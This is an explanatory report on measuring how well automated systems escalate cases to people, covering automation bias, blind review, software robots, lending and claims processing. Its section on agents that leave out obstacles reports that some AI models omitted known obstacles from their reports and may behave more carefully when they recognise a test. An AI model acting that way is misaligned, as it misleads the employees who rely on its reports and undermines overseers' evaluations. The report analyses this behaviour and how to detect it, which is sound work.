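The careful reviewer and the one who mostly copies avoid the same number of errors, but the company should respond to them differently. If the reviewer is careful, the company could save money by escalating fewer cases. If the reviewer mostly copies, the escalations are well chosen and the company needs to improve the reviews. Escalating fewer cases because of the low override rate would then make matters worse.

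Overrides may be wrong, so a high override rate doesn't prove that the reviews were useful either. The company has to check samples of both the overridden answers and the accepted ones. The accuracy gained from review is then the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a proposal to measure this bias by counting cases in which a person starts with the right answer and changes it after seeing a wrong one from the system. An override rate misses these cases because it is based only on the final decision.

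*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

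Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set containing errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none.

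In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments, with and without AI predictions, in written versions of real cases of acute breathing failure. On the decisions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. A company that relied on human reviewers but showed them such predictions would make them less accurate.

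Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced reviewers too, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

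The design of the review screen can also affect how often reviewers override the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If reviewers can approve an answer with one click but must fill in a form to change it, the override rate may be low partly because of the form.

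Automation bias doesn't appear everywhere. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, found no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. The first field trial to randomly assign a risk-score tool, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on its main outcomes. But the review describes this research as still at an early stage and calls for longer studies of how judges' overrides change over time.

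### Blind review

In a blind review, the person decides before seeing the system's answer. Agreement is then much better evidence that the system was right, though both can still make the same mistake. The company can also compare their accuracy fairly, because neither answer influenced the other.

Yan (2026) tested this order with trainee teachers in China (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*). They chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, and half of the AI recommendations were deliberately misleading. One group recorded an answer, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The other group saw the recommendation first.

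When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high for those who had answered first (95% interval 1.4 to 2.6). When it was correct, their odds were 0.82 times as high (0.60 to 1.13). The experiment therefore found no clear evidence that answering first reduced accuracy in these cases, but it couldn't rule out a substantial reduction. People who have committed to an answer may be slower to accept good advice.

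Yan also points out that if a reviewer sees the system's advice before recording an answer, agreement can't show whether the reviewer accepted it. If the company records each reviewer's answer before showing the advice, it can count how often reviewers abandon a right answer for the system's wrong one, and how often they do the reverse.

Hiding the system's answer has a bigger drawback, because reviewers also lose its correct suggestions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. If those effects held for escalated cases, showing the answer would help on average whenever the system was right more than about 26% of the time. For the students in the experiment, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points after incorrect feedback, the threshold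 would be about 42%.

People may also work differently than they would without AI, even when its answer is hidden. Jabbour and colleagues replaced the AI's wrong predictions with a message that it was deferring to the clinician. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians withheld needed treatment more often than they had without AI. By contrast, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife conservation data, found that people became more accurate when told that the AI had deferred but not shown its prediction. A company should therefore measure its reviewers' success rate with the same message and screen that they use in live work.

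Blind review takes longer when the reviewer has to repeat work the system has already done. To save time, a company can use blind review for a random sample of escalated cases and show reviewers the system's answer in the rest. If it checks the final answers in both groups, it can also measure whether seeing the system's answer makes reviewers more or less accurate.

### Random assignment to review

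A company can also randomly assign cases to a person or the system, as medical trials assign patients to treatments. With enough checked outcomes, the difference in accuracy between the two groups measures the effect of escalation. This method doesn't assume that accuracy changes smoothly at the threshold, and it can cover cases further from the threshold. Researchers have used experiments to study human discretion in lending.

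The main drawback is that the system decides some cases that a person would have handled better. In the running example, with a reviewer success rate of 0.90, leaving a case with *p* = 0.60 to the system costs 50 dollars on average. Palomba and colleagues consider random escalation impractical and unethical for this kind of system.

Randomising only near the threshold costs much less, because the two options are almost equally good there. If *p* is spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.90 and a coin toss decides each case, the average loss is $2.50 per case, or $2,500 for 1,000 cases, plus the cost of checking the answers. But the result applies only to cases near the threshold.

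Some cases must go to a person, even if an experiment would benefit from withholding review. For those cases, a company can randomly assign the type of review rather than whether a person reviews them. The result may not hold over time, since reviewers can lose skill as the system takes over more of the work.

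## What does the record of software robots and AI agents in office work show?

Long before language models could do office work, many companies were automating it with robotic process automation (RPA), software that logs in to ordinary office programs as an employee would and follows fixed steps. *Robotic Process Automation* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) gives the example of a software robot that processes a loan application. The robot copies the applicant's social security number from one system, uses it to look up a credit score in a second, and enters the score in a third. It then applies the lender's rules and sends an approval notice.

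This kind of software robot has no routing signal. It escalates a case only when it can't complete a step or when a rule requires it to stop.

### Technical exceptions, business exceptions and silent errors

| | What happens | Example | Does the robot escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical exception** | The robot can't complete a step | A screen fails to load | Yes |
| **Business exception** | A value breaks a rule | A claim has no policy number | Yes |
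| **Silent error** | Every rule passes, but the result is wrong | The robot pays an invoice that the supplier has since corrected | No |

Robotic process automation (RPA) teams call any case the robot stops on an "exception", whether or not it would have gone wrong. The robot may escalate a case unnecessarily because a screen failed to load at first, even though it would have loaded on a second attempt. If the robot makes an error without stopping, it has missed a case it should have escalated, but its log lists that case as completed.

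Lacity and colleagues describe robots that corrected meter readings at a large European energy supplier. Thousands of readings arrived each day, and an older system rejected impossible ones, such as a reading lower than the previous quarter's. A team of 25 to 30 people used to deal with the rejected readings. Robots took over the corrections that followed fixed rules and passed the rest to people, and the supplier planned to cut the team by about 60%.

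Suppose a customer's last reading was 41,200 and the meter now shows 41,960, but the customer types 49,160. A rule that rejects only readings lower than the last one would accept this, and the customer would be billed for 7,960 units instead of 760. A second rule that stopped unusually large increases would turn this silent error into a business exception, but it would also stop some correct readings and would still miss an error of 50 units.

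### The exception rates that companies report

Xchanging, an outsourcing company that processed premiums and claims for the London insurance market, began using software robots in August 2014. *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) describes one that staff named Poppy, which prepared the notes that insurance brokers use to submit premiums. Employees put each broker's data into a standard template. Poppy then checked the request and either completed it or set it aside for a person.

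By the end of 2014 Xchanging had automated ten processes, and the robots were soon working on about 70,000 cases a month. The manager in charge said people handled about 7% of the automated work, "mainly business exceptions", along with tasks that users didn't want robots to do. Technical exceptions were "incredibly low" and usually happened when an application was down or behaved unexpectedly.

By May 2015, the robots had a success rate of 93%, against an original target of 80%. Since 93% and 7% add up to 100%, "success" probably meant that a robot finished the case without a person, similar to the resolution rate in Salesforce's index. If so, the robots completed about 65,100 cases a month. If 1% of those were silent errors, Xchanging would have produced about 650 wrong results a month, and the success rate would still have been 93%.

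Xchanging also chose work that suited robots, meaning high-volume, standard tasks with clear rules, and rejected several processes before settling on the first four. One of its later projects, for electronic insurance policies, consisted mainly of business exceptions and still needed two employees. The 7% therefore can't be taken as typical of office work.

The evidence for the 7% is thin. It comes from one manager describing their own project, and the research was sponsored by Blue Prism, which supplied Xchanging's software. Blue Prism also sponsored the energy study. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), a case study in an academic journal, found that robots made routine work at the British phone company faster and more accurate, with annual returns of up to 200%. But a high return mostly reflects how much labour the robots saved, and they can save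 a lot of labour while missing exceptions. An independent check of randomly chosen completed cases would be much stronger evidence than any of these figures.

### Reading cheques and other documents

Software that reads documents can also escalate a case that breaks no rule, because it has a confidence score for each reading. The best-known early example is a cheque reader that Yann LeCun and colleagues described in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). Neural networks read the amount on each cheque, and the system rejected those it could not read with enough confidence, leaving them to a person. A cheque could therefore be read correctly and accepted, misread and accepted, or rejected.

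Suppose a bank's cheque-reading software reads 850 of 1,000 cheques correctly, rejects 140 and misreads 10. The bank could report an error rate of 1%, but the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cheques the software doesn't reject, is 10/860, or 1.2%. A weaker system that rejects 500 cheques and also misreads 10 has the same 1% error rate across all cheques, but its selective risk is 2%. To compare the two systems, the bank needs the number of cheques each one reads correctly, rejects and misreads.

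Confidence in a reading also covers only the risk of misreading. A forged cheque may be legible, so a confident reading does not rule out forgery. Language models reading long documents can miss a passage because software never gave it to them, as in Gun's study of annual reports.

### An escalation path that no case could reach

Many newer systems use fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied one at a large Chinese logistics company, where it recommended whether to approve or reject appeals over who was liable for damaged parcels. Undecided cases were supposed to go to a language model rather than a person, and human auditors reviewed every recommendation. But a fault that keeps undecided cases from reaching a language model could just as easily keep them from reaching a person in a system designed to escalate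 to one.

The program tried its rules in a fixed order and skipped the remaining ones as soon as one of them decided the case. In simplified form, the order was:

1. Decide cases with certain liability codes.
2. Weigh conflicting evidence about the packaging, such as statements in phone calls.
3. Apply rules added for recent kinds of appeal.
4. Approve every case that is still undecided.
5. Send every case that is still undecided to the language model.

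Step 4, the default approval, left no cases for the model in step 5. According to the documentation, under 1% of cases went to the model, but that figure described an earlier version, before developers moved the default approval ahead of the model. Zha and colleagues compared the reasons recorded for 3,349 cases with the program's standard wordings and found none that the model had written. By the rule of three, that result would rule out a rate above about 0.1%, and the code showed that the rate was exactly zero. Anyone comparing the log with the documentation would have found no contradiction, because zero is also under 1%.

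The researchers then removed the default approval so that undecided cases would reach the model. On the first run every call to the model failed, because the company's network settings sent the requests through a server whose traffic the model's server did not accept. The program approved the case whenever a call failed, so the results were almost the same as before and using the model seemed to make little difference.

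Once the researchers had fixed the connection, the model received between 13% and 20% of cases. Accuracy fell on all three test sets.

| Test set | Cases | Share sent to the model | Accuracy without the model | Accuracy with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases used to develop the rules | 993 | 13.3% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| Held-out cases | 1,462 | 15.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% |
| Recent week | 894 | 19.7% | 76.8% | 72.5% |

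Zha and colleagues say the model loses accuracy by rejecting too many appeals, when auditors approve about three quarters of them. That doesn't fully explain the recent week's fall in accuracy, which was equivalent to about 38 cases, because they report only 10 more wrong rejections.

Accuracy is also a doubtful basis for choosing between the two designs. According to a comment in the program's code, an approval is irreversible, while staff can reconsider a rejection, so a wrong approval is probably the worse mistake. Wrong approvals were also more common. In the first test set, auditors rejected about 250 appeals, and the program would have approved about 150 of those. Using the model there added 15 wrong rejections but removed about 5 wrong approvals. That would have been worthwhile if a wrong approval was more than roughly three times as bad as a wrong rejection.

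The program labelled each decision with a confidence level, but the labels were almost useless for choosing which cases to escalate. In another set of 139 cases, it labelled 70% of its right decisions and 64% of its wrong ones "high" confidence. Escalating every case not labelled "high" would have sent 44 cases to a person and caught 13 of the 36 errors. Choosing 44 cases at random would have caught about 11. Zha and colleagues suggest that high-confidence cases could gradually skip human review, which would be risky if the company relied on these labels.

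An organisation can find faults like these by testing the escalation path itself:

1. Count how many cases each rule decided and how many reached a person, and investigate any path with a count of zero.
2. Plant a case that should escalate and confirm that it arrives in somebody's queue.
3. Break the connection on purpose. The system should hold the case, not approve it.
4. Compare the final results with and without the path, counting expensive errors separately.

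The first test would have exposed the default rule, and the third would have exposed the approvals after failed calls. Developers should repeat all four tests whenever they change the order of the rules, because such a change cut off the model here.

### A bank's agent for customers in distress

Fixed rules can't cover every way a customer might show distress, but a language model may recognise signs that the rules miss. *Helping Customers in Distress*, published in May 2026, describes an agent that the British bank NatWest built for customers who report suspicious payments. The agent asks questions and classifies each case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive. A second agent looks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and directs those customers to other help, such as a phone line to a specialist team.

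Before release, the bank tested these handoffs with a set of trigger phrases and counted how often the agent made the right one. Precision and recall were above 90% in all the main scenarios. This is a planted-case test, so the recall applies to customers who express themselves in similar ways. The agent should easily recognise a customer who writes "I can't cope with this", but it may miss one whose answers just get shorter. A language model ought to handle paraphrases better than the healthcare controller that missed all 30 of them, but a test with set phrases can't measure how much better.

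The paper describes the agent as deployed but gives no handoff results from live chats. Getting them would take a lot of human work, because automated judges are poor at this kind of assessment. When GPT-4.1 rated the bank's conversations, its ratings matched human ratings 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. The ratings were yes-or-no, so a coin toss would have matched about half the time. The paper suggests that people may need to check emotionally nuanced cases.

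The first agent can also make errors that neither agent detects. For example, it may classify a scam as a dispute and send the customer to the wrong team. The bank reports classification accuracy only as an improvement on its old phone menu, so outsiders can't calculate how many customers would be misdirected. The improvement was up to 30.6% with about 3,000 simulated cases, but 16.0% when the bank's experts tested the agent. Simulated customers may have been easier to classify than people, but the two tests may also have used different models.

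### Agents that leave out obstacles

An agent working alone on a long task can also find a problem and not tell anyone. Suppose an accounts agent has to total a year's invoices and can't find the file for August. It could stop and ask for the file, or total the other 11 months and report the gap. If it presents the 11-month total without mentioning August, the employee who receives it has no reason to look for a missing file.

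According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* from November 2026, its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles of this kind from their reports in two tests. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. A model's behavior can therefore improve even as its reports become less reliable.

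*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats the finding from OpenAI's summary, which refers to "known obstacles". Better detection wouldn't help with an obstacle the model already knows about. Similarly, in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". An omission alone doesn't prove that a model was trying to deceive anyone, but the effect on the employee is the same whether or not it was.

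OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. A company that uses the same model in its own software without similar instructions may therefore see more omissions than a Codex user does. The tests may also understate the problem in live work, because a model that recognises a test may report obstacles more carefully. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

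These omissions are easier to find than most missed exceptions because the software around an agent usually keeps its own log of failed steps. Staff can list every task in which a file was missing or a tool returned an error, then check whether the agent's final report mentioned the problem. Some errors will be trivial, such as a search that worked on the second attempt. Testers can also remove a file or disable a tool on purpose and check whether the agent reports it.

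### How robots and agents miss exceptions

| | Rule-based robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails to recognise the exception** | No rule covers it | The model overlooks a gap or conflict |
| **Recognises it but doesn't escalate** | A default rule decides the case first | The model guesses, or works around the problem |
| **Tries to escalate but fails** | The connection breaks and the robot carries on | The agent calls the wrong tool or contacts the wrong team |
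| **Reports the result** | The log gives a standard reason for a wrong decision | The summary leaves the obstacle out |

If a robot's rule is wrong, every case that meets the rule's conditions will go wrong in the same way. While Zha and colleagues were developing their rules, one rule made the system reject appeals with a "shared liability" code. But the screen showed the current code, which an auditor might have changed minutes earlier while accepting the appeal. In one batch of 20 test cases, the system made six errors, which the researchers traced to two causes.

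Repetition makes these errors easier to fix. Of the 23 appeals that the finished program wrongly approved in the set of 139, 19 came from one branch of the rules. The researchers' written rules for language models included an instruction to reject an appeal that offered no new evidence against an earlier finding, but nobody had added that instruction to the program. An auditor who finds one such error can search the log for other cases with the same recorded reason. Sampling cases from each rule separately also makes sense, so that the audit includes rarely used rules.

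An agent following the written rules can apply an instruction that nobody turned into code, but that doesn't always make it better at catching problems. Zha and colleagues gave the written rules to Claude Opus 4.6 and compared it with the program on appeals that auditors had rejected. In the set of 139 cases, the model rejected 90% of those appeals and the program 28%. In the set of 993, the model rejected 12% and the program 39%. The smaller set had many more disputes about insufficient cushioning, but the researchers don't establish what caused the reversal. These figures measure rejection, not escalation, but the reversal is a reason not to replace a robot with an agent based on one test set.

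An agent's mistakes are also harder to group. The agent may take different steps in the same programs to handle two similar cases, and its explanation may omit the step that went wrong. An auditor can instead group cases by the kind of task, the tools the agent used and whether any tool returned an error.

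## What does automated lending show?

Mortgage software in the United States either accepts an application or refers it to a person, so its escalations are easy to identify. Judging whether it refers the right applications is much harder, because nobody can find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan.

### Accept or refer

American mortgage lenders often sell their loans to companies such as Fannie Mae, or insure them against default through the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. Fannie Mae and the FHA both provide software that assesses an application before the lender makes the loan.

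Fannie Mae's software, Desktop Underwriter, gives some loans the result "Refer with Caution". According to Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2015), these loans have a greater risk of serious delinquency than those marked "Approve", and Fannie Mae won't accept them as Desktop Underwriter loans if the data were accurate. The lender may still be able to underwrite the loan manually, by having an employee assess the application. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* allows this if, for example, serious errors in a credit report led to the result. The lender must then label the loan as manually underwritten when delivering it to Fannie Mae.

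The FHA's equivalent is the TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard, an algorithm that evaluates the borrower's credit history and application, then recommends "Accept" or "Refer" (RealTrends, 2019). The FHA's user guide requires a registered underwriter to assess every referred application in full.

Both systems refer applications mainly because the loan looks risky, not because the right decision is unclear. An applicant with a 60% chance of default is a clear refusal, but TOTAL can only accept or refer, so an underwriter has to handle that application as well as the borderline ones. A high referral rate may therefore mean that many applicants are clearly unsuitable, rather than that many decisions are uncertain.

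### Why default rates can mislead

Underwriters refuse some of the applicants the software refers to them, so nobody sees how the whole referred group would have performed. This limits the obvious test, which is to compare defaults on the loans the software accepted with defaults on the loans people approved after a referral.

Suppose the software accepts 800 of 1,000 applications and refers the other 200 to underwriters, who approve 80 of them. In both groups of approved loans, 5% default. The table shows two possible explanations.

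| | Software refers risky applications | Software refers applications at random |
|---|---|---|
| Referred applications | 200 | 200 |
| Would default if all 200 got loans | 40 (20%) | 10 (5%) |
| Approved by underwriters | 80 | 80 |
| Defaults among those approved | 4 (5%) | 4 (5%) |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 36 | 6 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 84 | 114 |

The lender sees 80 approvals and four defaults in both cases. In the first, the software found a risky group and the underwriters removed most of the bad risks. In the second, neither the software nor the underwriters could tell good risks from bad.

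The filtering can remove many loans. When the FHA widened manual review in 2019, analysts expected that many of the newly flagged loans would never receive FHA insurance, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA’s Revised Policy* (2019). A low default rate on the remaining loans would be weak evidence about the applications that TOTAL had referred.

### Reject inference

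Credit analysts use the term reject inference for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. It is the lending version of the selective labels problem.

Wrongful refusals don't appear in a lender's repayment records, and wrongful approvals may take years to appear there. A default doesn't prove that the approval was wrong, since a lender that rightly approves 100 loans, each with a 5% risk of default, should expect about five to default. Evaluators therefore have to compare default rates across groups of loans instead of counting every default as an error.

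Suppose a lender grants 600 of 1,000 applications. A repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $5,000, so lending is profitable if fewer than about 9.1% of borrowers (500/5,500) default.

| Credit score | Applicants | Granted | Defaults among those granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 450 | 9 (2%) | 50 |
| Low | 500 | 150 | 15 (10%) | 350 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 600 | 24 (4%) | 400 |

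Most of the refused applicants had low scores, so the borrowers' 4% default rate is too low an estimate for them. Applying each score group's own rate gives 50 × 2% + 350 × 10% = 36 defaults among the 400, or 9%. That is almost exactly the break-even point, whereas at 4% the lender should have approved them.

The underwriters may also have noticed problems that the score missed, such as an employer about to close. If the true default rate among refused applicants was 20%, the lender would have lost $240,000 by lending to all 400. The lender can't tell from its records whether the rate was 9% or 20%, so every correction needs additional data or assumptions.

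| Correction | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| **Reweighting:** borrowers stand in for refused applicants with the same score | Among people with the same score, the lender's choice had nothing to do with their chance of repaying |
| **Extrapolation:** a model fitted to borrowers predicts defaults among refused applicants | The same pattern holds for applicants riskier than any the lender accepted |
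| **Parcelling:** the analyst assumes a higher default rate for refused applicants, such as double | The chosen multiplier is right |
| **Selection model:** one model covers both approval and repayment | Something affected approval but not repayment, such as the strictness of a randomly assigned officer, and the model's form is right |
| **Outside records:** the analyst checks how refused applicants repaid other lenders | Those loans were similar, and the people who got them resemble those who did not |
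| **Random approval:** the lender grants loans to some applicants it would have refused | The lender chose them at random and offered its normal terms |

Approving some refused applicants at random provides the best evidence of how many would default. If the lender approved 100 of the 400 refused applicants at random and 20 defaulted, the estimated default rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%, which would rule out a rate of 9%. But the lender would lose about 60,000 dollars, 20 people would be left in default, and the full result wouldn't be known until the loans ended.

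### When lenders can adjust the model's advice

Randomising how much freedom people have to overrule a model avoids some of these difficulties. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) did this in *Machine plus man* with suppliers that let business customers pay later, a form of lending called trade credit. A credit-scoring company's neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave about half the suppliers a slider to raise or lower this limit based on their own knowledge.

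*Machine + Man* (2019), an earlier version by Costello, Down and Mehta, covers 428 lenders and close to 500,000 borrowers. Lenders with the slider increased their deviation from the recommended limits by 18% more than the control group, and late payments in their portfolios fell by 13% more. The improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, which the model probably had little information about. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

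The lenders made many small reductions and fewer large increases. The increases are especially useful for evaluation because a customer who repays more credit than the model recommended can show that the model was too cautious. Ordinary lending records rarely reveal this kind of error.

The experiment measured outcomes for only two months, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted. It also compared more human discretion with less, and didn't compare people with a machine.

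The results are less clear for customers whom several lenders were competing for. In the 2019 version, discretion worsened late payment among these customers. The published abstract reports only that the slider's effects were more pronounced in competitive markets. Orders grew much more for lenders with the slider, so some lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. An evaluator who looked only at late payments would count those decisions as mistakes, even if they were good for business.

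### People against a machine in car lending

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriters with full automation at a large American car lender. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to one or the other, with a 50% chance of each, resulting in about 140,000 loans.

The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for loans that people underwrote. Their default rate was 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) lower, which implies rates of roughly 22% for the machine's loans and 23.5% for the others. The machine's loans also carried interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, which probably contributed to their higher profit.

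People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones. In Jansen and colleagues' 2021 presentation of the results, the machine's profit advantage was about 4.2 points for borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, and 1.8 points for everyone else.

The researchers measured a loan's complexity by the likely size of errors in predicting its default. Escalating the loans whose outcomes were hardest to predict would therefore have sent people the cases where they did worst compared with the machine. In the cost rule's terms, the system's chance of being right falls on such loans, but the reviewer's falls further.

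Incentives may explain part of the gap. The underwriters were bidding against other lenders, and high-risk borrowers needed an exception and a higher interest rate to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. The underwriters were more likely to approve loans just below that limit, and those loans went to riskier borrowers. The table shows how much larger the machine's advantage in default rates was just below the limit than for nearby loans.

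| Months after the loan began | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra advantage for the machine (percentage points) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The first two differences were not statistically significant. An evaluator who stopped after a year would have found almost nothing wrong with these loans.

The experiment can show which process produced better loans, but not which one wrongly refused more people, because applicants whom the machine or an underwriter refused have no repayment record with this lender.

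### Which cases do people improve?

The two experiments are consistent if people help when they know something the model doesn't, and not just because a case is difficult. A supplier that deals with a small company every month may know why the company's last payment was late, while a car lender's underwriter may have little information beyond the application the model has already processed. A routing signal for loans should therefore account for what information a person could add, as well as how uncertain the model is.

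In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to record as numbers, such as an impression of the owner's reliability. They added less when their own interests were more likely to conflict with their employer's.

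The result also depends on how loan officers treat the AI's recommendation. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. A lender could therefore improve decisions on escalated cases without changing which cases it escalates.

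### The FHA moves the boundary

From April 2013, the FHA required manual underwriting for borrowers with credit scores below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. If the FHA's TOTAL scorecard recommended "Accept" for one of these borrowers, lenders had to change the result to "Refer", according to Mondaq's *HUD updates FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard*. The FHA withdrew this rule in August 2016.

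FHA (2019) reported that the withdrawal had contributed to a significant increase in higher-risk loans. By January 2019, more than 28% of newly insured loans went to borrowers whose debt payments exceeded half their income. From 18 March, the FHA changed TOTAL to again refer some loans with several risk factors. The announcement described these only as "certain mortgages", without a cut-off, and gave no default rates for comparing accepted loans with manually approved ones.

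An application that TOTAL could accept on 17 March might have to go to a person the next day because a new rule made it an exception, even though the borrower was just as likely to repay. Any jump in the referral rate that month would therefore reflect the new rule, not less reliable software. To compare escalation recall before and after the change, an evaluator would have to use the same definition of an exception for both periods.

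A fair evaluation of the underwriters' judgment would compare manual review with accepting all of these applications and with refusing them all. A later fall in defaults wouldn't prove that they had judged well, because refusing every application would also have reduced defaults. The FHA has some evidence on accepting the whole group, because lenders could make such loans without mandatory manual review between August 2016 and March 2019. The repayment records of those loans show how the group performed with less human filtering. But the pandemic began a year after that period ended, so loans made after it faced very different economic conditions.

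The car-lending experiment gives reason to doubt that people would do better with this group, since they compared worst with the machine on borrowers with low scores and high debts. But the comparison is imperfect because the car underwriters were under pressure to win business, and because an FHA referral brings stricter documentation requirements as well as a human decision. Those requirements could reduce defaults even if the underwriter's judgement added nothing.

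### What Upstart's automation figure counts

Upstart, an American company, uses AI models to assess personal, car and home loans that banks and investors fund. According to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), 91% of its loans were fully automated in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 92% a year earlier.

The 91% figure covers only loans that went ahead. Upstart counted 558,014 loans in the quarter and reported that 19.7% of rate inquiries led to one, which implies about 2.8 million inquiries. The roughly 2.3 million that didn't lead to a loan include people who turned down an offer as well as those who didn't qualify. The system handled about 98% of all inquiries alone if employees were involved in none of these, but only about 18% if they were involved in all of them. The true share is probably much closer to 98%, but the published figure isn't enough to establish that.

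Some applicants may also give up when an employee asks for more documents. The calculation leaves them out, which raises the automated share. Salesforce's index had a similar problem because it left out firms that had stopped using their agents.

The definition of "fully automated" also varies by product. For personal loans, it means that no one at Upstart was involved from the first inquiry until the borrower received the money. For car and home loans, it covers the process only up to approval, because some of them need a person to act before the borrower receives the money. The figure excludes Cash Line, Upstart's revolving credit product.

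The overall share of loans that are fully automated can hide large differences between products. Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that just over 25% of home loans were fully automated in the first quarter. On the next call, Upstart (2026) attributed the slight fall in the overall share to a change in product mix. If home loans grow faster than personal loans, the overall share can fall even while both products become more automated.

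None of these figures shows whether employees checked the right loans. Upstart's report that fraud has stayed very low as automation has increased is more relevant, but a fraud rate includes only discovered fraud. Repayment takes longer to judge. In mid-2026, Upstart still had only forecasts of the final returns on loans from 2023, and expected many of them to miss their targets. Those forecasts combined all personal loans, whether or not an employee had checked them.

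Upstart could test its checks on identity and income much sooner than it could test its credit decisions. Employees could verify these details for a random sample of fully automated loans. A forged payslip would count as a missed exception even if the borrower later repaid every instalment.

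## What does claims processing show?

Missed exceptions are easier to identify in claims processing than in lending because an insurer can reopen a refused claim, but someone has to review the refusal. Medicare checks a random sample of its claims every year. Elsewhere, a refusal often gets a second look only if the patient appeals.

### The path of a claim

When a claim arrives, an insurer's software typically runs a series of checks:

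1. It confirms that the form is complete and that the policy covered this person on that date.
2. It looks for an earlier copy of the same claim.
3. It compares the details with each other. In health insurance, for example, the treatment has to suit the diagnosis.
4. It compares the amount with price lists and policy limits, and looks for signs of fraud.

If the claim passes, the software pays it. Otherwise it can refer the claim to an employee, ask for more documents or refuse it. If the software may only pay or refer claims, every wrongful refusal involves an employee. If it may also refuse them, it can wrongly pay or wrongly refuse a claim on its own, and an audit has to cover both mistakes.

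Published automation figures count different things. Allianz's figure of 49.7% for German pet claims in 2025 counts claims that no employee handled. Lemonade, an American insurer, gave a figure of about a third in its 2020 share prospectus, counting claims that its software paid or declined alone. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 25* charts the cost of handling pet claims, but a low cost doesn't show that the right claims reached staff.

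The health insurer UnitedHealthcare said in December 2024 that it approved and paid about 90% of medical claims on submission. The share decided automatically could be higher or lower, because employees may have checked some of those claims and software may have refused some of the others. Cohere Health, whose software reviews doctors' requests for permission to treat, reported that it approved 85% of requests in real time and that clinicians reviewed the rest. That implies an escalation rate of 15% and no automatic refusals.

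### Medicare's random audit

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, estimates its improper payments through the Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) programme. According to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, reviewers check a stratified random sample of claims each year against the rules on coverage, coding and payment. The sample covers traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, and contains tens of thousands of claims out of roughly a billion.

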